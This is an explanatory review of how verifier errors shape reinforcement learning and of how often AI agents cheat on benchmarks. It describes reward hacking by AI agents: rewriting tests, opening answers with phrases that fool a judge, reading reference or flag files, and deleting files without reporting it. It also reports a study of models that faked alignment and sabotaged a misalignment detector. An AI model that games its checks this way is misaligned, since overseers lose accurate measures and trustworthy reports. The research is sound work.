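His argument begins with natural selection, which can take an organism's whole life to assess it, and does so only in the situations the organism happens to meet. Tests give faster feedback but also cover only some situations. A proof covers every situation within the specification, and a computer can check it quickly even if finding it took a long time. People who distrust the developer can run the check themselves.

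Chlipala's working example is CryptOpt, which searches for fast cryptographic code. It makes small changes to a program, such as reordering instructions, then measures how fast each version runs and keeps the fastest. A separate checker then verifies that the fastest version computes the same function as the original. The developers proved that checker correct in Rocq, another proof assistant, so nobody has to trust the search. Chlipala suggests that a language model could propose the changes instead, and the same checker would reject any that alter what the program computes.

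CryptOpt's fitness function combines a proof that the code gives the right answers with an ordinary benchmark to identify the fastest code. A timing fault could therefore make the search keep a slow program, but not an incorrect one.

Chlipala proposes studying self-improvement by building a verified compiler that compiles itself. A compiler translates a program from one language into another, usually from human-readable code into machine code. It is correct if the translated program behaves like the original. A compiler that is correct for every program also translates its own source code correctly, so the new compiler is correct too. The same argument applies to every later version. CakeML, a verified compiler, can already compile itself.

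This kind of improvement changes a compiler's speed or memory use but not its function. A compiler that always gave the same output for the same source code would stop improving after one round, because each new version would translate the source exactly as the last one did. Chlipala's proposed compiler would instead search many possible translations in parallel, so a faster version could examine more of them in the same time and might find a better one. Theorems on self-modification address the further difficulties of extending such guarantees to systems that change their own goals or methods.

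### The specification as the weak point

The main objection is that a proof protects only what the specification covers, so any mistake in the specification becomes the easiest way to pass. Chlipala accepts much of this and warns that proving the wrong property could be worse than proving nothing, because it would create false confidence.

He gives the example of an email server whose specification requires it to return a user's messages but allows any order. A server could meet this specification and still leak private information by ordering the messages according to the contents of another user's inbox. Specifying the order would not rule out leaks, because the server's response time could reveal the same information. Selection makes such omissions more dangerous. If a leaky design is also faster, a search that rewards speed will favour it, and every version the search keeps will still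 have a valid proof.

Chlipala's partial remedy is to define a set of behaviours that are each known to be safe and let the system choose one, provided its choice does not depend on secret information. This leaves room for new optimisations, but someone still has to decide which behaviours belong in the set.

Writing a specification can nonetheless be a better use of effort than judging each program separately. People can reuse it for thousands of candidates, and attempts at proof often expose its errors, as Aristotle's trivial proof did. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the developers of seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, had to revise their specification extensively to match the behaviour they intended. They could then apply the revised specification to later versions.

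The approach is limited by how well people can state what they want. For a compiler this is relatively easy, because the source program defines the correct behaviour. Olympiad problems are also precisely worded, yet the benchmark audit found many faulty translations of them. There is no agreed formal definition of a safe AI agent. Chlipala is optimistic that researchers can write useful specifications for AI agents, but he doubts that today's deep-learning systems would satisfy a good definition of alignment. He suggests designing future systems so that their behaviour is easier to specify and prove.

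## How training turns verifier errors into behaviour

Faulty specifications, narrow tests and easily fooled judges all affect the policy in the same way, by rewarding wrong answers or failing to reward right ones. The damage depends more on whether the policy can learn to cause these errors than on how common they are. In one arithmetic experiment, a verifier that rejected every answer written in English, and therefore almost every correct answer at first, only delayed learning. Another verifier, which accepted any response containing the word "python", left the model unable to do the task.

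Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* to compare random errors with systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the wording. A policy cannot learn to trigger random errors, because no choice of wording makes them more likely.

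### Random errors

Let r⁺ be the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong response, and r⁻ the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct response then earns 1 − r⁻ on average, and a wrong one earns r⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − r⁺ − r⁻

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses (r⁺ = 0.2) and rejects 10% of correct ones (r⁻ = 0.1). A correct response then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference, J = 0.7, is called Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the reward common to both kinds of response. The signal that separates right from wrong is therefore 70% as large as it would be with an error-free verifier.

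GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which changes this figure. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. If half the responses are correct, the gap is 0.7 / 0.497, or about 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. If only a tenth are correct, the gap is about 1.58, less than half the 3.33 for a perfect verifier. The same error rates therefore slow learning more on hard problems.

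In the team's simplest model of training, the policy gives a wrong answer with probability p, which changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise affects only how long that takes. If J is zero, training pushes in neither direction. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. The formula also implies that a policy that never gives a correct answer cannot start to learn, even with a perfect verifier, because p stays at 1.

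Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training a three-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping unit-test verdicts at chosen rates. The model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
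| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The order fits the theory, but training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one. If training includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the theory predicts that they wouldn't catch up, because the penalty counteracts the reward and the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on J.

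The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The J/σ formula explains this better than the late-training prediction to which the paper links it. That prediction implies that the verifier with no false negatives should have done better, but it did worse. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the formula gives a gap in advantage of about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because rewards stand out more when they are rare.

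Other experiments support this account but also show its limits. In one cited by Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen model trained with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, an overall J of 0.2, still scored 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

A third result contradicts the prediction for J = 0. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Training may have amplified useful habits that the Qwen model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark's problems before. Either way, J measures only the verifier's influence, and a model can change for other reasons.

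### Errors the policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They added one fault at a time to the exact check, trained a policy for up to 500 steps, and measured how often its answers were actually correct. Under the same sampling settings, the untrained models scored 20.6% (Qwen) and 16.2% (OLMo).

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
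|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

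The policies did more than insert the rewarded word. When that word was "Certainly", the Qwen policy began its responses with it and then worked through the sum, usually correctly. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly all passed, so the advantages fell to zero and learning stalled.

With "python", the policy began to write Python code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic, and training reinforced this habit. For the sum above, it reported about −33.05, when the correct answer is 79.637.

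A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. When the team halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, by allowing errors on only one side of the correct answer, accuracy ended lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo. The team suggests that the one-sided rule steadily pushed the policy towards overestimates or underestimates.

In the opposite case, the verifier that rejected English initially rejected almost every correct answer, so J was close to zero and the theory of random errors would predict almost no learning. But the Qwen policy switched to Chinese, and the OLMo policy repeated English words in a way that caused errors in the language detector. Both then earned rewards for correct answers and improved. A value of J measured before training can therefore soon be out of date.

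These faults were artificial and the task was simple, but the pattern was stable over three repetitions and also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Trigger frequency and advantage

To find out why some triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, training a separate model for each. Before training, they measured how often the phrase appeared and whether responses containing it tended to be correct. They call the second measure conditional advantage:

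C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain the phrase t

Here A* is the advantage a response would receive from the exact check. A positive C(t) means that responses with the phrase are correct more often than the others. The paper gives four examples:

| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
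| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

When a verifier wrongly rewards a phrase, training has more chances to reinforce it if the phrase is common. Whether this does lasting harm depends on what else tends to appear with the phrase. "To the result" appears in ordinary worked addition, so rewarding it also rewarded useful work, and accuracy reached a plateau. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the policy learned to repeat those instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and tended to accompany wrong answers. Correct responses without it earned the same reward, and the phrase disappeared.

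Gupta and Joshi say the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The product reflects that a trigger does harm only if it can appear and has a harmful behaviour attached, but it predicts the size of the loss poorly. It is about −0.017 for "reason step by", which ruined the model, and only about half that, −0.008, for "let me verify", which left the model unharmed. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors without multiplying them.

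How reliably a trigger earns its reward also matters. When "python" earned a false pass half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it, and training was almost normal. At 80%, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the exact check, so it doesn't depend on how often the fault occurs. A likelier explanation is that a wrong answer containing "python" earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer earned 1. When the fault always occurred, both earned 1.

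The policy also has to produce the trigger during training for a verifier error to affect its behaviour. The team repeated the "python" experiment with a model that had already learned to follow instructions. This model never wrote the word during training, so the error had no effect.

The team then replaced the faulty verifier with the exact check on some steps. Doing this once every ten steps overcame most of the plateaus. For "python", that rate only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it took an exact check on every second step. In most cases the policy still produced the trigger but combined it with correct work. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and gave no training signal, so the policy learned from the exact checks alone. If a trusted check uses a lot of resources, running it for half of training may defeat the purpose of having a verifier that uses fewer.

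### A judge that rewarded an opening phrase

The same kind of collapse has happened without a planted fault. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge was given the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and decided whether the response matched the reference. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped answering questions and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

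When the team tested the judge on questions from many subjects, it accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67.0% of the time and a single colon 49.2% of the time. If the judge made no other errors, a policy that could correctly answer fewer than 67% of those questions would earn more reward by outputting the phrase than by trying to answer. GPT-4o accepted the phrase 28.9% of the time, while a much smaller seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it 11.7% of the time, so a larger judge is not necessarily safer.

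Language models often begin an answer with such phrases, so the policy did not have to discover an unusual string of symbols. The phrase also worked on most questions. Whether a policy finds such a weakness still depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten training runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

### Learning to hack from a few examples

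A model may also have learned a hack before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number puzzle into a programming task. The model receives one file for its expression and another containing the test, and it can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target number to match an easier expression, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The verifier is therefore not external. A separate check against the original puzzle gives the true reward, which the model never receives.

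The team first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, both Qwen models, learned to hack, and the other six improved at the puzzle.

The team then gave those six models preliminary training on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The team had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to remove bad examples. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and those solutions passed too, so about 190 of the examples (1.2%) contained a hack.

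All six models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then learned to hack within about 100 steps, peaking at hacking rates of 80–90% during training. In a final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96% of the puzzles. The other models hacked less. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

Another experiment provides better evidence that the hacking examples, rather than the preliminary training in general, were responsible. The team fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. In all three models tested, hacking developed most slowly at 5%. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time at every level. At 5%, it had seen only 100 hacks, fewer than in the first experiment, so the proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number.

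The examples may also teach a particular way to hack. After seeing o4-mini's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B hacked almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without examples, always changed the target number. The two models also differ in size, so the examples may not have caused the difference in method.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some systematic false positives do not grow during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested this with MBPP programming problems, whose original tests accept some wrong programs. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main question and the standard for answering it before seeing the results.

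Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests, about three per problem, and another with about 105 different, automatically generated tests per problem. Each group had five runs of 400 steps on the same 250 problems. The main experiment used a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new problems, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any difference below 1.5 points as acceptably small. The final score used the same kind of test as the stricter training, which should if anything have favoured the models trained that way.

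The policy did not seem to be learning the rewarded errors as a strategy. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed roughly level throughout training, and untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single exploit.

Only about half of the programs counted as false positives were actually incorrect. The rest failed the stricter tests for other reasons, such as faults in those tests or running out of time.

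These errors did not spread, perhaps partly because GRPO gives all passing programs in a group the same advantage, whether they are correct or wrong. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was wrong, so wrong programs received all the positive advantage, but the share of such groups did not grow.

These results apply to small models and short training. The groups gained less than three points on new problems, so weak tests had little improvement to reduce, and a loss of 0.75 points would not be negligible by comparison. In an unplanned analysis, stricter tests gave a 1.6-point advantage on new problems whose original tests were also weak. That result depended heavily on a few problems and did not clearly appear in two other model families.

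### A testbed where hacking was slow to appear

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI describes an attempt to make models learn to hack. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, some as simple as inserting a particular comment. Each kind had its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier identified false passes. The problem descriptions included hints that a model could use to work out the exploit.

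The group trained Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters in many ways. The models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Much of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier missed.

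A later experiment measured the ability to hack separately from the tendency to do it. After training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the other 13 kinds when prompted for them. Without such a prompt, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The slow learning may therefore reflect the Qwen 3 family's low tendency to hack unprompted more than the strength of the verifiers.

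This conflicts less with *Countdown-Code* than it first seems to, because Qwen3-8B did not learn to hack there either until it had seen o4-mini's solutions. It then hacked most of the puzzles, which suggests that reinforcement learning amplified behaviour the model had picked up from those solutions. The tasks also differ, since rewriting the test in *Countdown-Code* works on every puzzle, whereas each of EleutherAI's exploits worked only with its own verifier.

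### Mistakes shared across problems

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether the number of problems on which a verifier accepts a wrong answer determines if training amplifies that answer. They used a tiny model with about 100,000 parameters, 64 multiplication problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. This kept the false-positive rate constant while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

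They compared the results with an ideal form of training that includes a KL penalty. As in the formula for majority voting, this training raises the odds of whatever earns a reward by a fixed factor, so the starting model determines the trained policy's hacking rate. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The wrong answer remains a quarter of all accepted answers, however long training lasts.

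Actual training works through parameters that all the problems share. If one problem rewards the wrong answer "07", the update can also make "07" more likely on the others. Problems that reject "07" push it back down. Under simplifying assumptions, the combined push has the same sign as

u − V

where V is the policy's overall pass rate. The quantity u is the share of the model's "07" answers that fall on problems accepting it, weighted by how strongly an update on one problem affects another. If the model gives "07" equally often everywhere, the weights are equal and a tenth of the problems accept it, u is 0.1. With a pass rate of 50%, training pushes the answer down. If nine-tenths accept it, training pushes it up until the pass rate exceeds 90%. The verifier's false-positive rate doesn't appear in the formula, but other parts of the update are about as large, so the formula is only a rough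 guide.

In the experiments, about 13% of the starting model's accepted answers were wrong. Training with GRPO lowered that share by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and raised it by 66 points when the same wrong answer worked on all of them. When each problem had its own copy of the model, so that an update on one problem could not affect another, the number of problems a wrong answer worked on made almost no difference.

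The amount of hacking depended on the learning rate. With the Adam optimiser at the rate the team selected, a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem produced no clear average increase in hacking. At three times that rate, hacking rose by 60 points. At still higher rates, even wrong answers that the verifier accepted on only one problem became more common.

Counting errors can therefore be a poor way to decide which ones to fix. The team compared removing one wrong answer shared by every problem with removing the same number of errors scattered across the problems. Removing the shared answer left the policy 8 points more accurate than removing the scattered errors at one learning rate, and 38 points more accurate at another. The verifier's reward was at least 97% in every case, so it would not have revealed the difference.

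This may explain the conflicting results. The false positives in Zhang's study are specific to particular problems, while the hack in *Countdown-Code* works on every problem. The judge that accepted "Thought process:" also had a weakness that applied to most questions. Li and colleagues propose this explanation for Zhang's study and *Countdown-Code* as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured u in either.

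Some evidence does not fit this explanation. Zhang's false positives stayed level, whereas the tiny model's isolated errors usually became rarer. The verifier that rewarded "let me verify" did so on every problem, yet the phrase disappeared. Six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* also failed to learn a hack that would have worked every time. Whether a verifier error is shared across problems may affect what happens to mistakes a model already makes, but a hack that works everywhere has little effect if the model hardly ever tries it.

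The tiny model is also a limited guide to real ones. Its shared errors are identical two-digit answers to several problems, which the team put into the model before reinforcement learning began. In a large model, a shared error could be a general habit, such as listing labels in a logic puzzle, that produces different text each time. Li and colleagues suggest measuring u on Zhang's released outputs to see whether it predicts the errors that training amplifies.

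## How often current models cheat, and whether cheating spreads

Most experiments on how training reinforces exploits use small models and loopholes that the researchers planted. Evaluators study finished commercial models similarly, by giving an agent a task with a loophole and recording how often the agent uses it. Published rates range from under 1% to nearly 80%. The rate depends as much on the test as on the model. GPT-6 Astra's rate, for example, is below 10% on one test and 47% on another.

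### Tests that only a cheat can pass

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A program that follows the instructions fails the tests, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate, and nobody has to read a model's work to tell whether it cheated.

However, a capable agent may notice the contradiction. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent might then treat the tests as broken, repair them and tell the user. That agent passes and is counted as cheating, although many users would welcome the repair.

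The team demonstrated the problem with a chess test built by others, in which the agent has access to a chess engine and cheats if it uses the engine to get a move. The original prompt described the test as a measure of the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do without help. GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the team changed that sentence to refer to "other players", the rates fell to 15% for Astra and zero for Fable. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the drop for Astra is too large to be chance.

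### CheatBench

Phan and most of the team work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. They designed CheatBench so that its tasks look possible. Each task has a situation that calls for honest work, a clue pointing to a way to cheat (a honeypot), and a definition of what counts as cheating. In one task, the agent competes in a tournament to work out where photographs were taken, using visual clues. The image's metadata names a file that contains coordinates. Noticing the file name is allowed, but trying to read the file is cheating. The prompt doesn't forbid reading the file, because the team wanted to measure whether agents respect expectations that people normally leave unstated.

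In nine of the ten categories, a language model or a program generally examines the record of each run and labels it as cheating or not. In many tasks, a failed attempt to cheat also counts as cheating. The tenth category, sycophancy, measures how far a model's probability estimates move towards the user's opinion. If a model answers 40% without information about the user and 55% when the user believes the claim, it has moved 15 of the 60 points between 40% and 100%, or 25%. The overall score is the plain average of the ten categories.

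| Model | Overall | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 100% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 94% | 34% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
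| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 100% | 0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 40% | 93% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 55% | 100% | 15% |

The averages combine very different rates from different kinds of task. More than half of Opus 5.5's score comes from mathematics, where it often opened a planted archive that supposedly contained a proof. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in every knowledge-work run but in none of the board-game runs. Many of the rates come from about 20 runs, so a zero is weak evidence that a model never cheats. A model that cheats in one run out of ten would show no cheating in 20 runs about 12% of the time.

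Opus 5.5's low score is also recent. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) covered an earlier set of CheatBench results, in which the lowest cheating rate for any model was 48.2%.

In one run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its ability. After the checker had rejected seven designs, the model searched for a colleague's files. It noted in its recorded reasoning that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look, but it read one of them with its next command.

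Several CheatBench tasks look possible, but honest work cannot satisfy their checkers. The protein checker accepts only planted sequences, the writing checker never rates a piece as equal to another candidate's unless the text is nearly identical, and the jigsaw checker rejects the true number of pieces. These tasks measure what agents do after honest work has repeatedly failed, which may differ from what they do on tasks they can complete. Impossible checkers do not explain all the cheating, though, because Grok 4.7 sought help or altered the game in every run of the chess and Go tasks, where the positions are winnable.

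### How wording and software change the rate

Phan and colleagues also repeated the tests with a reminder at the end of the prompt:

| Model | No reminder | Told not to cheat | Told to do its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 59% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 13% | 16% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 17% | 22% |

Astra's large drop suggests that much of its cheating happens only when the prompt doesn't state the rule. Astra may not have recognized that the reference files were off limits, or it may follow explicit instructions but give little weight to implied ones. The rates alone are consistent with both explanations. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's developers, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that reminding models of the rule can sometimes manage the problem, but that badly worded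 reminders can have unintended effects.

Cheating rates also depend on the software surrounding the model. The main results use each company's own agent software. When the team ran Muse Spark 1.3 in a general-purpose harness instead, its average cheating rate over nine categories rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Astra's average barely changed, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games.

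Phan and colleagues conclude that earlier models cheat less, partly because they find fewer of the planted clues. The evidence for this is stronger for Gemini models than for OpenAI's. They compared models on four tasks, using only the examples that every model had completed. Across all examples in those tasks, the published cheating rates average about 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with about 56% for GPT-5 and 61% for GPT-6 Astra. In creative writing, GPT-5 cheated far more often than Astra.

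Agents cheated more often in runs where they voiced a suspicion that their honesty was being tested (74.6%) than in other runs (62.3%). The suspicion may not have caused the cheating, because finding the planted clue gives an agent both a reason to suspect a trap and an opportunity to cheat.

### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests covering 20 models. Its reward hacking figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that the company ran each variant five times.

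The test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion, but it would have passed a check of free disk space.

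Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer models had lower rates than Flash, at 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon.

Small differences between low scores mean little. A model that cheated in one of five runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8% (20% / 25). GPT-6.2 Astra's score could therefore come from cheating in a single run.

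Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether each cheating label is fair. Gray Swan (2026) states in its press release that it funds the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and follows a published conflict-of-interest policy. It also runs private evaluations for AI laboratories, so some of the companies it ranks may be its customers.

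### Why the two sets of rates cannot be pooled

Four models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | Between 0.7% and 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

The CheatBench and Gray Swan results for GPT-6 Astra differ by at least a factor of five. CheatBench sets hard or impossible tasks and leaves a way to cheat nearby, while Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary. CheatBench counts reading the first few lines of a reference file as cheating, even if the agent then discards them and admits what it did. Gray Swan counts deleting another team's file, which would not fall under any of CheatBench's categories. Sycophancy makes up a tenth of the CheatBench score and is measured on its own scale, not as a share of runs.

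An average of the two rates would therefore have no clear meaning. Neither rate estimates how often a model cheats in normal use, which depends on how often users set tasks like those in the tests. The rankings are more consistent across the two tests. Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 in both, although which of those two cheated more depends on the test.

### Cheating in cybersecurity tests

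The definition of cheating also affects measurements on a single benchmark. Cybench consists of cybersecurity exercises in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. An earlier audit, the Meerkat study, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports cheating in 37.1% of passes.

The later study, *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Models searched the internet for published solutions, read flag files in the evaluation software and looked for clues in the container's metadata. According to the paper, the Meerkat study looked at fewer models and counted a web search only if it found a published solution. The later study also counted failed attempts, probing of the test software, and searches that named the exercise or event. These broader criteria explain some of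 the difference between the two rates, and the choice of models probably explains some of the rest.

With no instruction about cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of runs passed without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. The strictest prompt listed prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test software.

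Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found lower rates in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 runs each. These are lower bounds, because an audit can miss cheating.

Asking models whether they cheated is a poor way to find cheating that an audit missed. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they called their actions wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted the action, they often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) concluded instead that earlier models understood what users wanted, because they exploited bugs in METR's scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked.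 Both accounts may be right about different cases, since searching the web during an exercise is easier to mistake for permitted work than tampering with scoring code is.

### A time horizon that depends on how cheating is scored

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The same model behaviour therefore produced estimates that differed by a factor of about 24.

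Suppose that on tasks that take a person 32 hours, a model succeeds honestly in 30% of runs, passes by cheating in 30% and fails in 40%. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the 60% rate puts the model's time horizon above 32 hours. If cheating becomes more common as tasks get harder, as it did in the logic puzzles of Helff and colleagues, the choice of how to count cheating matters most at task lengths near the model's limit.

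None of these treatments shows how well the model can do the tasks without cheating. Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, but it may have cheated because that was less work. Excluding cheats leaves only the runs in which the model did not need to cheat or found no way to, and those runs may be on easier tasks.

### From cheating to broader misconduct

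A model that has learned to cheat on programming tests may only cheat on more of them. The larger concern is that training could also teach it to deceive people or sabotage their work when there is no test to pass.

In a November 2025 Anthropic study of whether cheating spreads, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack rewards, in one version by training it on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's production training, and it learned to hack. Its scores on all six of the team's misalignment tests worsened at about the onset of hacking, which the team defined as the point when hacks succeeded in more than 2% of the attempts in a training step. A comparison run used the same environments but discouraged hacking, which makes it unlikely that programming practice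 alone caused the change.

The tests covered behaviour not obviously related to passing a unit test. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to accept safety rules. When asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then answered that its goal was to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

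Training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming work. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to hack, the study does not estimate how likely an ordinary training run is to discover the same exploits and change in the same way. It does show that the spread can happen in environments a laboratory really uses, without anyone training the model to deceive.

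### Permission to use the exploit

MacDiarmid and colleagues also varied what the training prompts said about hacking. Prompts that allowed or encouraged hacking greatly reduced the broader misalignment, while strict warnings against it made the misalignment worse. Anthropic calls the permissive version inoculation prompting and, according to The Decoder, already uses it.

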